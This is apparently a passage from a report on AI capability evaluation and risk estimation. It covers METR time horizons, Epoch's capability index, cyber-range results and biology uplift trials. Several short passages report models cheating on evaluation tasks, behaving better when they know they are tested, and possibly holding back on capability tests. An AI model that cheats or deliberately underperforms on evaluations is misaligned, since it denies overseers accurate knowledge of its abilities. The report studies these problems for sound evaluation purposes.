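Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data give Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, so the model should succeed at about 70% of three-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The curve is so shallow that small errors in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 45% instead of 50%, the horizon would be 8.6 hours, and at 55% it would be nearly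 17.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. The model is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The success rate is an average, and results on individual tasks can vary widely. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore complete one dangerous task reliably but consistently fail at another of the same length.

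Equal jumps in the horizon do not always represent equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Current models are well past this flat region, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be others among tasks longer than any in the suite, so a jump from one week to one month might mean very little or a great deal.

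### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index does not require anyone to time people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it, which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

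Suppose α is 1 throughout and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0. The old model's capability is then 0. A newer model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. It also scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. The newest model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 88%, so its capability is 4. The oldest and newest models have no benchmark in common, but we can compare them because the middle model took both.

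Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Linking benchmarks lets the index outlast any one of them. In the example, the newest model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and a model with a capability of 5 would score 99%, too close to distinguish them reliably. On the harder benchmark, they would score 88% and 95%. Epoch can keep the easy benchmark for comparing old models and add harder ones for new models, as long as some models have been tested on both. It still needs a supply of harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models had yet done well on them.

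The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch rescales these numbers for the published index. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 161 on Anthropic's version of the index is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

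A single number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Similarly, a model with unusual skill in biology could be more dangerous than other models with the same score.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection: capability has no scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. This is a serious problem for anyone who estimates the time to a threshold by dividing the remaining gap by the speed of progress, because 12 points near the threshold may not represent the same improvement as 12 points further back. It matters less when the threshold is itself a rate of progress on the index, as in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues,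 though the choice of rate still needs justification.

The two measures broadly agree. Among models measured both ways, Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

### When the tasks run out

In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails as well as enough that it completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length could be almost anything beyond them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

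The model's distance from a threshold depends heavily on where in the interval its true horizon lies. One proposal would halt development at a horizon of two months, which is 334 hours by METR's count of 167 working hours in a month. The horizon would have to double 2.6 times to reach 334 hours from the top of the interval, 55 hours, and 5.3 times from the bottom, 8.5 hours. At the doubling time of about 129 days estimated from METR's data, that difference amounts to more than 11 months of progress.

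METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion in January that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely change their doubling time.

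Near the ceiling, the result also depends on choices that should be minor. In METR's note on modelling, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and without them it was steeper and crossed 50% earlier. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published reduced the horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was.

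Results on individual tasks are still informative even when the curve is not. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. But of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had completed 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. The model could therefore do some work of that length, wherever the curve crosses 50%.

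Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it sometimes cheated on the tasks. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

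### What evaluators have used since

METR has responded mainly by writing harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, reports its new measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If so, the time horizon now exceeds the longest tasks in the original suite, which took about 30 hours.

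Time horizons can also be inferred from other benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a line between Anthropic's version of the ECI and METR's earlier results, and extends it to newer models. It predicted 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is within METR's interval but more than twice METR's central estimate of 17.4 hours. METR's suite had no tasks long enough to determine which figure is more accurate.

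Timing people on tasks is expensive, so *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how hard a new benchmark's tasks are from models' results, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already done. This could provide time estimates for many more tasks at little cost. But the conversion depends on the relation between human time and difficulty for models, which Nguyen and Fithian found almost disappears between two and 30 minutes. The conversion would also be an extrapolation for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on.

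METR has also begun timing people as they use different models on the same research problem (METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). These trials have no fixed limit on task length, but they measure how much a model helps a person rather than what it can do alone.

### Why the score is a lower bound

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out its best performance. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, but it could still miss a better setup.

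The choice between two competent scaffolds may not matter much. When METR replaced its own testing software with a widely used alternative, it tested five models on the same tasks with both. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the one for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores, and both did better with METR's older software. These changes are much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in the hacking example. The largest gains probably come from giving a model tools it lacked, so an evaluator should first ask what a determined attacker would add.

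More attempts can raise performance too. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the gain is usually smaller. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if METR's runs were independent, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. A model that fails a task once will often keep failing it for the same reason, so evaluators cannot calculate the effect of extra attempts from the success rate alone and have to run them.

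METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI systems as typically aware that they are being tested, and as behaving better when they are. It adds that capable models may also hold back on tests of ability. Giving such a model better tools and a larger budget would not fix this, because it can waste both.

Cheating inflates scores, so a raw score is not automatically a lower bound on what a model can do. Before treating it as one, evaluators have to read the successful runs and discard any that involved cheating. METR uses automated checks to find suspicious runs and then has several people review them.

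### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart argued that more intensive testing could not solve these difficulties, because no method can show that evaluators have found the best way to draw out an ability. A model can also learn from the material it is given during a task, so it might fail every component of a dangerous task in separate tests and still pick up the missing skills while attempting the whole.

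To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to know what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could do. It is therefore enough for them to be better than the attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities. They can gain this advantage by testing versions without safety training, or by training a model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose it if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. The advantage is also much harder to maintain against a government than against amateurs.

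The exception does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since it might deliberately fail the tests or use abilities that no evaluator had discovered. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that tests of current models cannot reliably forecast the specific abilities of later ones, because those abilities may not be predictable from precursor skills.

Later work has weakened the claim about forecasting, at least for general ability. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By November, the longest measured horizon was about 40 hours, if the report of a working week is right, although METR had changed its tasks. Her forecast was too low but of the right order of magnitude, which makes it useful for preparing protections. This does not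 contradict Barnett and Thiergart's narrower point, because a forecast of the horizon on software tasks cannot identify which model will first be able to design a pathogen.

Evaluators have also become more careful about elicitation, budgets and cheating. Their results are now a more trustworthy lower bound on what a model can do, but they still don't establish an upper bound. At most, they can support a conditional claim, such as that a group with certain tools, money and skills probably could not get a model to do a particular task. A claim like that may be all a developer needs when assessing misuse.

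Evaluators cannot make such a statement about a model that recognises the test and holds back, so Barnett and Thiergart's argument stands on this point. METR is considering highly realistic simulations and ways of detecting when a model is reasoning about being tested, but it does not yet know whether simulations can be made realistic enough.

### How far test scores predict real work

METR's original tasks were tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results a computer could check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR later found that performance also dropped substantially when people, instead of a program, judged the whole piece of work.

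Developers train models extensively on tasks that can be scored automatically, and the November measurements suggest that progress on these does not fully carry over to other tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers rated none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can finish a week of checkable software work may therefore still be poor at deciding which work is worth doing.

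Time horizons also vary by subject. In a note on their limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian cite 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time humans take on a task was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A model's horizon on software is therefore not a sound basis for inferring its skill in a biology laboratory.

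Employers and attackers also need different levels of reliability. According to METR's note, some jobs are not worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, so even the 80% horizon can overstate how useful a model is to employers. An attacker who can try the same thing on 100 companies may need only one success, so the 50% horizon can understate what a model makes possible for this kind of harm. Results are also easier to check for some attacks than for others. An attempt to break into a computer visibly works or fails, but a flaw in a plan that takes months may not show until the end. Scores on tasks with checkable results are therefore likely to be a better guide to hacking than to long operations that depend on judgement.

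### Signs that a measurement has failed

Scores close to 100% are the easiest sign to spot that a benchmark no longer measures capability reliably. In Ho and colleagues' formula with α at 1, a rise from 50% to 51% is a capability gain of 0.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.70, two thirds of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A few faulty questions can create or hide that one-point rise. METR's note makes a similar point about reliability. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

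A wide confidence interval is a problem when it is large compared with the gap between the estimate and the threshold. For Claude Mythos Preview, the interval covered 2.7 doublings, and the central estimate was 4.3 doublings short of a two-month horizon. The same interval would hardly matter if the threshold were 20 doublings away.

It is also a bad sign when reasonable analysts get very different answers from the same runs, as with the figures of 11, 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing only one of them would have hidden the failure, so evaluators should report the result under each defensible scoring method.

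Finally, evaluators should repeat the test with larger token budgets. Suppose a model completes 30% of tasks with one million tokens per task, 45% with ten million and 60% with 100 million. Each tenfold increase adds 15 points, and there is no reason to expect the gains to stop at the largest budget tested. The evaluator should therefore treat 60% as a minimum and estimate what the model could do with the largest budget a serious attacker could afford. If the scores were instead 58%, 60% and 60%, more tokens alone would probably add little, though better tools still might help.

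## Turning test results into estimates of harm

A high test score shows that a model can do something under test conditions, but whether anyone comes to harm also depends on the attackers, their targets and the defences they meet. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that tests of hacking skill leave out most of these factors, and recommends that assessors study how attackers adopt AI and what they could do with it. A score can mislead in either direction. A model that can break into a heavily guarded network may add little harm if few groups want to do so, whereas one that writes slightly better scam emails may add a great deal because criminals send so many.

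Risk modelling fills in the missing quantities. For each kind of attack,

expected harm a year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between two cases:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $12 million, so AI has added $7 million. The total more than doubles, although neither input does, because the two increases multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls the increase in attempts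 volume uplift and the increase in success rate efficacy uplift. It also describes target uplift, the ability to go after richer and better-defended victims, which mainly raises the harm per success.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the most developed method for estimating these inputs. It has six steps:

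1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The categories that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, which they cut down by asking which have happened before, which are plausible and where AI would help most.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that have to succeed and the damage from a success.
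3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. Pick indicators of AI capability, usually benchmarks. A good indicator is unsaturated (the best models still score well below the maximum), validated by other researchers and relevant to a step in the scenario.
5. Ask experts how each input would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

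When every step of an attack has to succeed, analysts multiply the steps' chances of success, as they do for failures in a reactor. If an attacker can succeed by either of two independent routes, with chances of 30% and 20%, the attack fails only when both routes fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

The fifth step requires the most judgement. Experts estimate, for example, how likely a crime group with full access to a model would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest the model could solve. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating test scores to probabilities. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer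 then draws a value for every input from one expert's ranges and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times across the experts. The result is an estimate such as "a 10% probability of more than $5 billion of damage a year", which a regulator could compare with a risk threshold.

Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and there are few of them. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play the part of several experts. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups, and estimates based on two similar benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These results show consistency, but the estimates could still be wrong.

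They also tested the baseline estimates by sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, three of them deliberately false. The expert objected to all three. The check was clever, but it used only one expert and covered a field with plenty of data.

The method has two weaknesses that matter particularly for catastrophes. Murray and colleagues expect it to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, because the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average outcome, not the spread of outcomes. They also assume the number of attackers stays the same when the chance of success rises, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

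The curves can also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues name Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, as the main indicators in the existing cyber risk models. By mid-2026 the best AI models scored about 93% on Cybench, so a curve built on it was almost useless for assessing their successors.

### The cyber range used as an indicator

Anterola and colleagues based their cyber calculation on a different indicator, how often a model completes the simulated 32-step attack mentioned earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulation, called The Last Ones, as a cyber range, which is a practice network with planted weaknesses. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

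In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished the range in six of ten attempts. That version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times in ten attempts, while OpenAI's own test report gives two completions.

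Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. At 95% confidence, six completions out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and two out of ten with a rate from 3% to 56%.

The range is also easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra could exploit flaws across many well-protected systems, which suggests that the lack of defenders in the test is already a weaker reason to think real targets are safe than it was in spring. An attacker with a larger budget might also do better than the test results,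 because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens while performance was still improving.

### From $500 billion to $68 billion

The calculation starts from the cost of cybercrime without AI, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence. The first two amounts come from scaling up an American survey of individuals and a British survey of businesses to the whole world. Surveys include victims who never complain to the police. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a baseline built on complaints would be far too low.

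Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from ordinary phishing to attacks on a whole country. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview, open to the public over the internet, leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of these extra attempts succeed. The added harm is

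16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the success rate comes directly from the cyber range results. A 10% increase on a baseline of 50,000 attempts means 5,000 more attempts. If 60% of those succeed and each causes $4 million in damage, the added damage is $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the estimated increase is $67.9 billion a year, or nearly 14% of baseline damage.

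Anterola and colleagues compare this $67.9 billion total with the $1 billion in the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because most of the total comes from small crimes rather than single large incidents. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions. All but one of the figures are theirs; the figure for existing attackers comes from applying their inputs more widely than they did.

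| Assumption changed | Harm added by AI each year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline is $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline is $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Model never completes the cyber range | $49.9 billion |
| Existing attackers also succeed more often | About $164 billion |
| Defenders' AI cancels half the added harm from common attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders' AI cancels all the added harm from common attacks | $18.25 billion |
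| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.32 billion |

Anterola and colleagues are most confident that every version of the estimate exceeds $1 billion as long as the model is open to the public. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost any model that helps criminals at all would exceed it. A model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion. The range result, the only direct measurement of the model in the calculation, accounts for about a quarter of the total, and the rest comes from assumptions about phishing, scams and common malware. The dollar figure is therefore a poor way to tell which model crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept this, and justify their proposed minimum standard by the first full completion of the range, regardless of the dollar estimate.

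Anterola and colleagues' figure of $164 billion includes only the harm from extra attempts, as though criminals who were already active gained nothing from AI. If the success rate for phishing rose to 12% for everyone, the added harm would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Making the same change for the other kinds of attack where they expect AI to improve success gives a larger total.

An annual average is also a poor guide to the worst attacks. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model like Mythos Preview hardly helps with the most advanced attacks, which add only $0.25 billion a year to their estimate. That assumption looks dated after Astra, but even if the extra attackers were as successful as today's experts, these attacks would add only about $3.6 billion, raising the total by 5%. One additional $10 billion attack every 40 years would add just $0.25 billion a year, so someone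 worried about catastrophe should look at the probability of such an attack separately from the total, which is made up largely of scams.

### When defenders use AI too

The $67.9 billion estimate leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. This omission matters most for common attacks, which account for $49.65 billion of the total and which Anterola and colleagues think defenders' AI already handles best. If defenders' AI offset 25%, 50% or 75% of that amount, the total would fall to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. Even if it offset all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, mainly from attacks on large companies.

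However, this adjustment can only cancel harm that AI has added. A better spam filter would also stop scams that criminals were running before they had AI. If defenders' AI reduced the original $500 billion by 14%, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI could reduce cybercrime overall, though nobody has the data to tell. So the calculation doesn't establish whether AI increases or reduces cybercrime overall. Even a net reduction would not rule out catastrophe, since fewer scams would not make up for an attack on a power grid.

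### Which inputs are guesses

Only the $500 billion baseline and the range results come from outside the calculation. Anterola and colleagues chose the other values, which they describe as illustrative. These values set how the baseline divides among kinds of attack, how many extra attempts AI causes, how often common attacks succeed, and how much each form of restricted access reduces the harm. They adjusted the ten baseline amounts to total $500 billion, so raising one means lowering another. The percentages for defenders' AI are also hypothetical.

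The 60% success rate on the range is only a stand-in for the success rate against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied expert estimates for each step of a comparable ransomware attack and got an overall success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh as high. They did not use this lower figure, which would have cut the contribution from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

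The guesses about access matter most in practice, because they make restricted release look acceptable. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. Anterola and colleagues present this as a target for auditors to check, and do not claim that any existing scheme meets it. Restricting one company's model also protects people only until anyone can download a similar one. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones, and it later found a smaller gap.

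Better data on total damage would not show much about AI's effect soon. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that the records are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI, and a 14% rise would be undetectable when the baseline could be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in who fraud operations hire.

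### Asking experts about a single capability

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) avoids some of these problems by modelling one kind of attack, worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle is finding an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without anyone having to click on anything.

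Between July 2025 and January 2026, 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records answered each round of a survey. They compared a world without further AI progress with one in which a freely downloadable model let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high in the second world. Expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars.

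The respondents agreed on the rough size of the risk but disagreed sharply about how willing governments would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. Their agreement could be misleading, since their errors on these factors may have cancelled out.

The median expert expected AI to provide this capability in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti say both dates looked conservative once Mythos Preview appeared. Estimates of what would happen *if* the capability arrived are less affected by errors in timing. They are also more useful for a threshold, because evaluators can test for the capability instead of relying on a date.

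Events in 2017 support the idea that a single obstacle was holding the risk down. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion. The attackers could already manage the other steps and had lacked only the exploit.

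### Biology has much less to go on

Most of the inputs this method needs are missing for biological weapons. Analysts can correct a bad estimate of cyber harm using breach reports and crime surveys, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero, which leaves no record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many they harm. Experts can still estimate the chance that a hypothetical group would get through each stage of an attack, and careful questioning can make their answers more consistent, but nobody can check those answers against real attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore do not estimate expected deaths.

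Biology has no indicator comparable to the cyber range. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%. Several developers use this test and models can still score higher on it, but it covers only one stage of the process from planning to attack. Anthropic's uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closest to covering the whole process, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders can't repeat them. No existing test is validated and covers every stage while still leaving room for higher scores.

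In those trials, people using Claude Opus 4 produced protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning signal. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. The first two ratios are weak evidence of a steady rise towards 2, because the samples were small and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals. If each group had ten people and scores typically varied by half the average, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.3 to 3.1, and the difference between 1.82 and 1.97 would be too small to distinguish from chance. The lower result for Opus 4.6 might also be due to chance, or the model might have detected the trial and given less help than it could.

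Even a precise score ratio of 2 would not mean that an attack was twice as likely to succeed. A protocol can score twice as high and still contain one error that makes it fail, or lose marks for flaws that would not matter in practice. Before anyone could use the score in the formula, they would need to know how it relates to the chance of success, and nobody has established that.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks model a procedure in virology. Half the participants could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

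Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before stopping. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

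Whether that is reassuring depends on the threshold. In the earlier invented calculation, the tolerable increase in attackers' chance of success was sixfold, or 1.5-fold on more pessimistic guesses. A 2.6-fold increase would be well below the first limit but well above the second. The trial also tested beginners with models from mid-2025, so it can't show what experts could do with those models, or what anyone could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

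The trial shows why test scores are a weak guide to laboratory work. The same models performed strongly on biology benchmarks, but participants struggled to get accurate answers from them for one task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

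### How one hard stage limits the risk, and how that could end

If an attack requires every stage to succeed, its overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance at the hardest stage. Take an invented process with three stages. The chance of success is 50% at each of the first two and 0.1% at the last, so the overall chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000

If AI made the first two stages certain, scores on tests of those stages would reach 100%, and the overall chance would quadruple to one in 1,000. Further improvement at those stages could not raise it further. If AI then raised the chance at the last stage from 0.1% to 1%, the overall chance would become one in 100.

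Anterola and colleagues think biology currently resembles the middle of this example. AI helps most where attackers lack information, but physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill still hold them back at later stages. This explains how models can get top scores on planning tests while measured uplift over the whole process stays low.

The protection would end if AI began to help with the later stages. Anterola and colleagues point to software that helps design biological molecules, AI systems that guide people through laboratory work as they do it, and robots that do the work themselves. Each lets people get from a machine what used to require a skilled person. None of the research they cite demonstrates a complete attack, but they conclude that the barriers are eroding and call the reassurance time-limited.

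Even today, protection may also be weaker than the simple product suggests, because an attacker can get past some stages by any one of several routes. Three independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, give nearly a 3% chance of getting past the stage. Anterola and colleagues say experts still disagree about how many such alternative routes exist.

Groups that are good at one stage also tend to be good at the others, so multiplying the average chances for each stage underestimates the chance of completing them all. Suppose 1% of groups are highly competent and have a 50% chance of completing each of three stages, while the other 99% have no chance. The average chance at each stage is 0.5%, and multiplying the three averages gives about one in eight million. The true average chance of completing all three is 1% of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 800, which is 10,000 times higher. To avoid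 this error, experts have to estimate the chance at each stage for a group that has already completed the earlier ones.

A rise in those estimates for the later stages would be the clearest sign that the protection was ending. But no existing test covers delivering a weapon, so a model could make that stage easier without changing any scores.

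## Reading chips, data centres and training compute

Evaluators can test a model only after a developer has trained it. The chips and data centres come first, often by a year or more, so counting them gives some early idea of what developers will be able to do. An assessor has to work out separately whether anyone has enough computing power to train a dangerous model and whether anyone has enough to run a dangerous number of copies of one.

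The number of copies of an AI model needed to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. Terrorists who want help with a pathogen might need only one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the size of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at about 500 gigabytes when compressed. That would fit in the memory of three recent Nvidia chips. Attacking thousands of companies at once, or doing the work of a developer's research staff, would take far more copies and chips.

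### Enough to train a dangerous model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. This assumes the chips achieve 40% of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Together they would do 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds. These inputs are illustrative, though the chip speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

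In September 2024, a cluster of that size was the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ operations in two days and 10²⁸ in about 200 days, but 10²⁹ would take more than five years. Anyone who thinks a dangerous model needs 10²⁹ operations can therefore be fairly confident that nobody will train one at a single site before 2028. That confidence isn't justified if the figure is 10²⁷, because Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, already took about half that, 5 × 10²⁶.

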